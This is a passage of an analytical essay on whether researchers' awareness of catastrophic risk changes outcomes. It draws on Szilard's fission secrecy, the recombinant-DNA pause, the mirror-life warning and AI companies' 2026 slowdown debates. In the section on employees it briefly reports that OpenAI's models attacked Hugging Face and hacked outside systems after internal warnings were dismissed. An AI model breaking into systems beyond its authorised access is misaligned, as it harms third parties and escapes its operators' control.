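Open discussion seems more common inside the companies. The interviews support this, and the public statements are consistent with it. But *Pacing the Frontier* was for company employees, so the absence of professors from the list is not evidence about universities. A fair comparison would put the same anonymous questions to random samples of technical staff at the companies and in university departments.

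The companies also differ widely. Anthropic supplied 533 of the first-day signatories, while Meta, a much larger company, supplied 62. Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has always recruited people who share that concern. Its employees' views may therefore reflect whom Anthropic attracts more than what people learn by building advanced AI.

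## How researchers' awareness could reduce risk

Researchers' concern about a technology lowers the risk only if it changes what they or other people do. The awareness argument depends on this happening often, and it has five premises:

1. Researchers are often the first people who can see how work in their field might lead to an existential catastrophe.
2. Their choices affect how likely or how severe such a catastrophe is.
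3. They cannot act on a danger they do not know about.
4. Many of them do not know about it.
5. If somebody told them, enough of them would change what they do, in ways that lower the risk.

Surveys can test whether many researchers are unaware of a danger, but most have instead measured researchers' beliefs or priorities. The best evidence of low awareness comes from Field's survey of AI experts and the early seminars for life scientists. Surveys and experiments can also test part of the last premise, which is whether people change their minds or their work after learning about a danger. They can't show whether those changes make a catastrophe less likely.

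The evidence on whether researchers see dangers early, and whether their choices matter, has to come mainly from history, because these are questions about how technologies develop. People can't deliberately act on a danger they don't know about, but they may still help to reduce it by following rules written by the few who do. A student who has never thought about pandemics can still handle a virus safely if her laboratory enforces good rules.

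### Six routes from awareness to lower risk

Aware researchers could reduce risk in six main ways, which need very different numbers of people:

| Route | Who must be aware |
|---|---|
| Choosing other projects | One researcher if hardly anyone else could do the work, otherwise most of the field |
| Setting norms within a field | A few leaders to begin with, then most of the field unless funders or journals enforce the norm |
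| Withholding dangerous results | Everyone likely to get the same result, or the few editors who would publish it |
| Moving into protective work | One researcher for a small project, many for a large one |
| Advising governments | A few experts whom officials trust |
| Warning the public | One researcher to begin with, and usually a few well-known ones before people listen |

Researchers who choose another project reduce risk most when the dangerous one needs rare skills. If only three people could build a certain virus, one of them might delay it for years by studying something else, but her decision would make little difference if 300 laboratories could build it. Many biologists made this last point when Dando and Rappert asked whether scientists should refuse to do risky experiments.

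Protective work does some good even if a researcher's former colleagues all carry on with dangerous work. For example, a biologist could stop making flu viruses more transmissible and start work on a vaccine against many strains. This is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sundaram lists it among the options that Bostrom has proposed for a world in which some future invention could destroy civilisation. The aim is for protective technologies to arrive first, so that the vaccine exists before anyone makes the virus. But it is hard to tell which technologies are protective, since a better way to grow viruses would help both vaccine makers and attackers.

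The effect of awareness depends on how many researchers need to be aware. Suppose 20 researchers are in a position to notice a danger, and each independently has a chance *a* of being aware of it. The chance that at least one is aware, and so could raise the alarm, is 1 − (1 − *a*)^20, while the chance that all 20 are aware, and so could keep a result secret, is *a*^20.

| Chance that each researcher is aware | At least one of 20 is aware | All 20 are aware |
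|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 12% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 82% |

Low awareness therefore makes it slightly harder to raise an alarm but far harder to keep a secret. In real fields, however, colleagues have similar training and learn from one another, so all 20 may miss the same risk, which makes an alarm less likely than the table suggests. Even a fully aware group can fail to keep a secret if one member disagrees about what to do.

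### The case for governance by scientists

Sundaram gives the fullest account of how norms might reduce existential risk. She objects to the idea that governments must either leave science alone or control it from above. Bostrom has compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. He sees much stronger surveillance and global government as one way to avoid disaster, but concedes that this might not be desirable overall. Leaving the problem to the market would not work, because no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

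Sundaram argues that both approaches overlook how scientists already steer one another through training, professional rules and the habits of particular laboratories. One of her examples is "DIY biology", which people do outside universities and companies. In her interviews, she found community laboratories that screen new members, expect people to work in pairs or groups, and require them to follow a code of ethics, whereas writers on existential risk often imagine a loner engineering a virus in a garage. Members who help run a laboratory also have a strong reason to protect its reputation.

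AI researchers have tried something similar. A 2017 conference produced 23 principles for beneficial AI, and in 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the wider effects of their work. These examples show that a field can adopt norms without waiting for a law. They are weaker evidence that such norms reduce risk, because an author can describe a model's dangers carefully and still release the model.

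Sundaram wants courses on existential risk tailored to each discipline. She also wants professional bodies to add global responsibility to their codes of ethics, which mostly cover matters like plagiarism, and institutions to send a wider range of working scientists to meetings on biological weapons. Because established scientists may be uneasy about speaking out alone, she recommends collective pledges, such as an oath on climate change that scientists in Britain can sign.

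Sundaram acknowledges the limits of raising researchers' awareness. A scientist may be "an authority" on a technology without being "in authority" over how a government uses it, and a regime that wants a particular weapon can overrule its scientists' norms. Doctoral students usually work on what their supervisors choose, so teaching students alone may change little. Sundaram also warns that greater awareness of catastrophic risk could make people more willing to accept intrusive surveillance. Timing is another problem, because a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about what it will do.

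### Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy about fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard faced this problem of timing. In 1933, soon after he fled Nazi persecution and came to England, he began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle strikes an atom's nucleus and releases more particles, which strike other nuclei. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on private papers and interviews, Szilard patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and warned it of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

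In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that action would seem premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They disliked secrecy, suspected that he wanted money from his patent, and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he was then considering.

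In January 1939, Szilard learned that other scientists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to cause further splits, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In recollections published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard explained that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

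In February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, and said he might send a cable about secrecy later. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to a journal the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought publication was a matter of scientific morality, but he gave way to Szilard and Edward Teller, and the group asked the journal to wait.

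Szilard's friends then quickly built an agreement. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubting that secrecy would work. Joliot's team refused, and in April it published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

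The French knew what Szilard feared, and Hitler alarmed them too. But they thought a bomb was many years away, believed in open science, and doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual promise. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. A mistaken news story suggesting that Americans had already published the key result seems to have made them decide to publish. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, gives a slightly different reason: a letter that an American journal had printed before everyone joined the agreement. In either version, more awareness of the danger would not have been enough to stop them from publishing, though a clear, early request from someone as eminent as Fermi might have been.

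Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard held back his calculations for a nuclear reactor, and Fermi, after losing his temper, agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Louis Turner of Princeton also delayed a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though he had not realised it.

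Then, in June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they had not seen its connection with fission. This is good evidence that unaware researchers can release dangerous information by accident. Szilard and Eugene Wigner had persuaded another physicist, Gregory Breit, of the danger in long conversations, and he had already begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a small committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on fission, without any government involvement.

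Breit's committee greatly reduced the number of people who had to recognise a dangerous result. Authors no longer had to, because editors would pass their papers to someone who could. Breit also planned to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors gave up less by cooperating. But scientists accepted the scheme partly because German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

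It is hard to say whether Szilard's awareness made the world safer. Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. But Szilard also wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to begin building an atomic bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). He wrote it out of the same fear that had led him to slow down Germany's research.

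### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different sources and copy the result inside bacteria. Nobody had been harmed, and most people involved thought direct harm unlikely. But scientists who heard about the work at a 1973 conference wrote publicly to the US National Academies asking for a study of the hazards. Paul Berg, whose laboratory had done some of the first experiments, then led a group that asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they could meet. As far as anyone knows, they all complied.

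The meeting took place in 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. After three days, the participants agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, to use bacteria and carrier DNA chosen for safety, and to keep postponing some work, including experiments with DNA from dangerous microbes. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on the meeting, as Ornes (2026) recounts in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

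A few leaders were enough to start the pause, but everyone able to do the experiments had to cooperate. Cooperation was easier to get than it had been for Szilard because the field was new, the leaders were giving up experiments of their own, and they asked for a delay rather than permanent secrecy. The official rules then let later biologists work safely without sharing Berg's worries. Sundaram cites the legal scholar Silja Voeneky, who thinks that a pause with wide support among scientists can work even better than a treaty if journals refuse to publish research that violates it.

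The participants had other motives besides fear of the experiments. Ornes quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says that it began to produce guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. Sundaram raises the suspicion that scientists wanted to prevent stricter rules from outside. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a few lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The participants dealt with accidents, which they could reduce by technical means, and avoided the question of how people might deliberately use the technology.

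Asilomar is strong evidence that researchers can agree to stop work before anyone gets hurt. But nobody knows what the postponed experiments would have done, so there is little evidence that stopping prevented a catastrophe.

### The warning against mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned against doing so in the journal *Science*.

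*Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, explains why mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise and attack bacteria largely through molecules that fit together by shape, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and mirror bacteria that did so might multiply unchecked. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could therefore spread through soil and oceans and repeatedly infect people, animals and crops.

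Scientists could have investigated the risk from mirror organisms decades earlier. According to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), a group of chemists warned in *Science* in 1992 that these organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and urged anyone hoping to make them to think first. Synthetic biologists did not take up the warning. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes that the argument seemed almost purely theoretical at the time. *Biological risk from the mirror world* (2024) explains that many scientists who considered the question assumed a mirror organism would hardly interact with ordinary life and would therefore be harmless.

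In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who was there, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was "cool". He recalled that the group included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists. The foundation later awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, and funders in China and Europe supported related projects.

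The alarm began elsewhere. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies the risks of biotechnology, had long wondered whether mirror cells might be dangerous. Zimmer (2024) reports that he took his concerns to Open Philanthropy, which funds existential risk research. Ornes reports that someone there had also suggested looking into the subject, and that Open Philanthropy began funding Esvelt's research in 2019. Over dinner in February 2022, Esvelt described the problem to Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong.

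Relman asked leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists to find a mistake in the argument. None could, and each found something in it that was new to them. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant to work towards creating such cells. She became convinced of the danger and was embarrassed not to have seen it herself. Glass said he felt ill when he realised where 20 years of his own work might lead.

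This is the clearest case of unaware researchers changing course once somebody told them of the risk. But they had lacked specialist knowledge from neighbouring fields. Chemists did not know how close biologists were to building a cell from scratch, biologists did not know what large mirror molecules chemists could make, and neither group knew enough immunology. A general lecture on existential risk would not have taught them this, though it might have led someone at the 2019 meeting to ask what would happen if a mirror bacterium escaped. The scientists also spent months trying to refute the argument in detail before they changed their minds, which is far more scrutiny than most courses could offer.

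Researchers and funders have responded quickly since the warning:

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers sign a statement at Asilomar against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| 2025 | UNESCO's bioethics committee recommends a precautionary global moratorium |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy announces that it will not fund work towards mirror organisms |
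| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers publish a brief on the risks |
| July 2026 | The RAND Corporation publishes a strategy for preventing mirror life |

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has also ruled out funding such work, and Ireland reports that scientists have scaled back or abandoned earlier projects. Some of those who issued the warning wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still aiming to create mirror life. But as of February 2026 there was no formal moratorium, and Britain's main public research funder had only added the subject to its guidance on misuse.

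The response also depended on researchers having little to give up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria seem to lack substantial benefits. Adamala and colleagues want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these could make longer-lasting medicines. The harder dispute is about mirror ribosomes, which would let scientists produce mirror proteins efficiently. Adamala would stop short of making them because a living mirror cell would then be fairly easy to make. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks that mirror ribosomes would be medically useful and that a living mirror cell is still far out of reach.

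Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that they would compete badly with ordinary bacteria and would not survive well. Other critics point out that some sugars on natural microbes already occur in both mirror forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. One speaker at a National Academies workshop thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. Biosecurity researchers in Britain have proposed testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which would not require building a mirror organism.

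Protective research has started too. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection is a good example of differential technology development, because it would help to have the method before anyone makes the organism. But detection would not be enough on its own. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect only some places, since nobody could deploy them across the natural world. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, likewise treat such measures as a limited fallback, because containment might be impossible after the first successful experiment.

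Scientists who fear mirror life want everyone to know about the danger, whereas Szilard wanted to keep his knowledge to as few people as possible. Kalra and colleagues think secrecy about mirror life would be unworkable because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that it would also make governments distrust each other. They acknowledge that someone might still pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings or think they could control it as a weapon. Whether spreading awareness reduces risk therefore depends partly on whether the information helps people who want to prevent a disaster more than people who want to cause one.

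### Why successes are easier to find than failures

Famous cases make awareness look more effective than it probably is. If researchers noticed 100 serious dangers and reduced ten of them, their success rate would be 10%. But if historians wrote about eight of the successes and only five of the failures, those 13 accounts would show a success rate of 62%.

Failures to follow up a warning are easy to miss because they usually leave only a letter or a forgotten paragraph, and the worst would leave nobody to study them. Historians are interested in Szilard's rejected 1935 proposal because others later built the bomb, and writers mention the chemists' 1992 warning because scientists returned to the subject 30 years later.

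Some successes are hidden as well. In the 2007 survey, some American life scientists said they had dropped experiments for fear of misuse, and hardly any of those experiments will appear in a history book. Scientists who find a dangerous technique may also deliberately keep it secret. One reader of *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, an online discussion of the 2024 warning, welcomed it partly because secrecy about other biological dangers makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious they are, and mirror life finally gave people a concrete example to discuss.

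It's also unclear which of the famous cases were successes, because the absence of a catastrophe could mean either that researchers prevented one or that the alarm was false. Berg's group and the mirror-life scientists got their colleagues to act. But if the postponed DNA experiments were harmless, or if Ellington is right that mirror bacteria would barely survive, acting prevented no catastrophe and may have delayed useful research.

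The three cases therefore suggest that researchers can see dangers early and that a few of them can change what a field does. They are weak evidence that telling researchers about a danger usually changes their field. To estimate how often it does, historians could start with warnings instead of results. They could list every warning about a new technology that *Science* published in the 1990s, then trace whether anyone changed their work and whether the danger turned out to be real. The list would include the chemists' letter of 1992, which would have counted as a failure for almost 30 years.

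## Why aware researchers may still fail to reduce risk

People who know about a danger may be unable or unwilling to reduce it. Many life scientists feel responsible for considering how their research could be misused but seldom do so, partly because of career pressures. In AI, the obstacles are easier to see because some of the people most worried about the technology run the companies that build it.

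### Competition between AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also explained why his company builds AI at all. He thinks holding back would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026), but all three continued to build AI.

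A simple game shows why. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, and one company's leaders value the possible results as follows:

| Leaders' view and choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the danger, slow down | 6 | 0 |
| Unaware of the danger, race | 10 | 3 |
| Aware of the danger, slow down | 6 | 0 |
| Aware of the danger, race | 5 | 1 |

Unaware leaders do better by racing, whatever the rival does. Aware leaders value racing less because it might end in disaster, so they prefer to slow down if the rival does too. But if the rival races, they still prefer to race, because slowing down alone would lose them the business without removing the danger. With these invented numbers, aware leaders should slow down only if they think the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

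So awareness can make an agreement possible without bringing one about. The companies would also need a way to check on each other, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted governments to help develop it.

### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

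*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no accident or security breach prompted the six-week pause in pretraining. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is good evidence that concern can change what a company does even when nothing has gone wrong.

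However, the delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic has continued its other research. When the training run starts, it can use what the researchers have learned in the meantime.

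Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, and Lifland gives the group's own estimates for two earlier milestones:

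| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
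| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waiting periods do more because they would apply to one model after another. But Gould and Bostock point out that research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their figures and the group's were calculated with the same model, so theirs are not an independent check. Lifland also stresses that the group's estimates for the longer waiting period are very uncertain.

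Days of delay also don't measure everything Anthropic gained. If six weeks of security work stopped a foreign government from stealing the new model, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

Other people who fear AI think Anthropic has done far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that Amodei's proposals are like slowing from 90 km/h to 85, when the driver needs to stop. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

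Lifland's group and Amodei disagree partly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland's group expects it to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it thinks only an international agreement would give enough time. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about needing such an agreement. Both sides know the arguments well, so more awareness would not settle the disagreement.

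### The US government's refusal to slow down

If companies cannot agree to slow down on their own, governments could require them to. President Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei published his September essay. NPR reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

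David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone, as Anthropic soon did, but this does not answer the worry that its rivals will use the time to catch up.

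On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found that Congress was divided and inactive in mid-September, and thought major safety laws were unlikely before a serious incident.

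The government accepts some kinds of control. In July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Trump also accepted that AI needs some regulation, though *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (PBS News, 2026) notes that he gave no specifics. But he refused to slow AI development.

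Researchers who are aware of existential risk may not be able to reduce it by advising governments. Trump had heard the warning about existential risk from the heads of leading AI companies and did not believe it. More signatures from researchers might help if he doubted that experts were worried, but they would not remove his fear of losing to China.

### Employees who raise concerns

Most researchers do not run companies, and their employers can overrule or dismiss them. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

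OpenAI said an investigation had found that the people it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit the company had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

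Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the policies said. In the letter, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) dates to 8 October, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If an employee who works with outside evaluators no longer knows what might get her fired, she may share less even if OpenAI acted fairly.

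A more direct example of employees' limited power came a week earlier. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, some employees warned executives of a danger, and the company still did not prevent the harm.

But employees can be powerful when many act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board removed Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days.

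Both cases show that companies fear losing skilled staff, but also that the power this gives staff is limited. Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons in 2025, and OpenAI's employees used their power to restore a chief executive, not to slow down AI. A protest about existential risk would need a large share of the staff to agree on what the company should do. A researcher who resigns alone, as one did from Anthropic in September, can draw public attention but gives up any say in what the company does.

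### Founders who feared the technology

Fear of a technology can also lead people to build it, as it led Leo Szilard to help start the American atomic bomb project. Three of the leading AI companies have founders who were already worried about AI when they started the companies.

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a LessWrong interview the next year, he named AI as his number one risk for this century, just ahead of an engineered disease. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he suggested in an email to Musk that nobody could stop AI development, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, and Amodei left it with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021.

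People who warned about the dangers of AI may have helped AI companies to start. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but the claim about DeepMind is plausible because its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute.

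The usual defence is that others would have built advanced AI anyway, with less care. There is good evidence that others would have built it. Google started a deep learning team in 2011, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But OpenAI seems to have sped up the race. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" and hurried to release a rival. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, but this delayed public competition by only a few months.

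The second half of Amodei's defence is a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company pushes its rivals to be careful too. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

This is his own account, but the order of events fits it. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The British government was also pressing companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason the other two published theirs.

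Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition worsens the risks, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

A worried founder who joins the race reduces risk only if she is likely enough to end up in the lead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 16% if she stays out. If she joins, everyone hurries more, and the risk is 20% if a careless rival leads but 10% if she leads. If her chance of leading is *q*, the total risk is 10*q* + 20(1 − *q*) percent, which is below 16% only if *q* is more than 40%.

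Founders are likely to overestimate *q*, since people who doubt they can win seldom start companies. If three founders each think they have a 50% chance of leading, at least one must be wrong. This matters because each new company was partly a response to distrust of an earlier one. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AI to Google, and some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. A company that improves its rivals' behaviour without leading would need a lower *q*, so the argument depends heavily on the strength of the Race to the Top, which nobody has measured.

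### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers think talk of existential risk makes things worse by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this case in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also objected that describing AI as a powerful mind hides the responsibility of the people who build and sell it.

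If an AI system wrongly flags a family for welfare fraud, an official who thinks of AI as a product would ask who sold the system and who checked it, while one who thinks of AI mainly as a future superintelligence may see today's errors as minor.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various risks worried them.

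Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. This is strong evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make the public forget present problems.

However, the experiments tested the public rather than researchers, and measured worry rather than behavior. Someone can worry about two things at once, but a professor with money for four doctoral students cannot give all four places to bias and all four to alignment. Legislators also have limited time. A few headlines probably influence people much less than years in a department where most grants fund one subject.

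AI Impacts' survey suggests that researchers, too, can worry about both existential risk and present harms. To test whether work on one takes resources from the other, researchers could compare departments that won a large grant for work on existential risk with departments that narrowly missed one. If the winners went on to publish less about present harms, the critics would be right about how research is done, even though the public's worries did not change.

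### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Effective altruists have paid for much of the work on existential risk, so researchers who dislike the movement may also dismiss warnings about the risk. The movement's reputation suffered in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

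Some people who take the risk seriously dislike the way others talk about it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that some of the least sensible people warning about the risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He thinks their language sounded like religion or science fiction and made a backlash inevitable. This is only his impression, and he has a reason to distance his company from people who want it to stop. No one seems to have surveyed researchers on whether they discount warnings linked to effective altruism.

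Researchers might be more receptive to warnings about hazards in their own field. One virologist could warn another that a particular experiment might start a pandemic, without mentioning longtermism or the end of humanity. The quick response to the warning about mirror life fits this idea, but biologists had little to give up, so we can't tell from this case how much the framing mattered. They also listened even though effective altruist money had funded some of the early work.

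Nobody seems to have tested this on researchers directly. Severin Field's experiment compared texts about AI that differed in author, argument and style as well as framing, so it could not isolate the effect of any one of these.

A professional society could run a better test cheaply by emailing a safety checklist to 1,400 randomly chosen members. Half would get a message about accidents and misuse in their own field, and the other half would get the same facts plus a paragraph about human extinction. The society could then count how many people in each group opened the checklist. If 10% opened it in one group and 15% in the other, a test of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People who ignored the email would count as not opening the checklist, so non-response would not bias the result.

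However, biologists who receive a narrower message about accidents in their own laboratories may improve their gloves and air filters without asking whether anyone should create the organism at all. The Asilomar meeting's focus on accidents had a similar weakness. An experiment should therefore also test whether people who received the narrower message can later describe the worst possible outcome.

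### Is awareness necessary, and is it enough?

It helps to separate the claim that researchers' awareness is necessary for reducing risk from the claim that it is sufficient. The awareness argument is often taken to mean the second, that risk will fall once researchers know about it.

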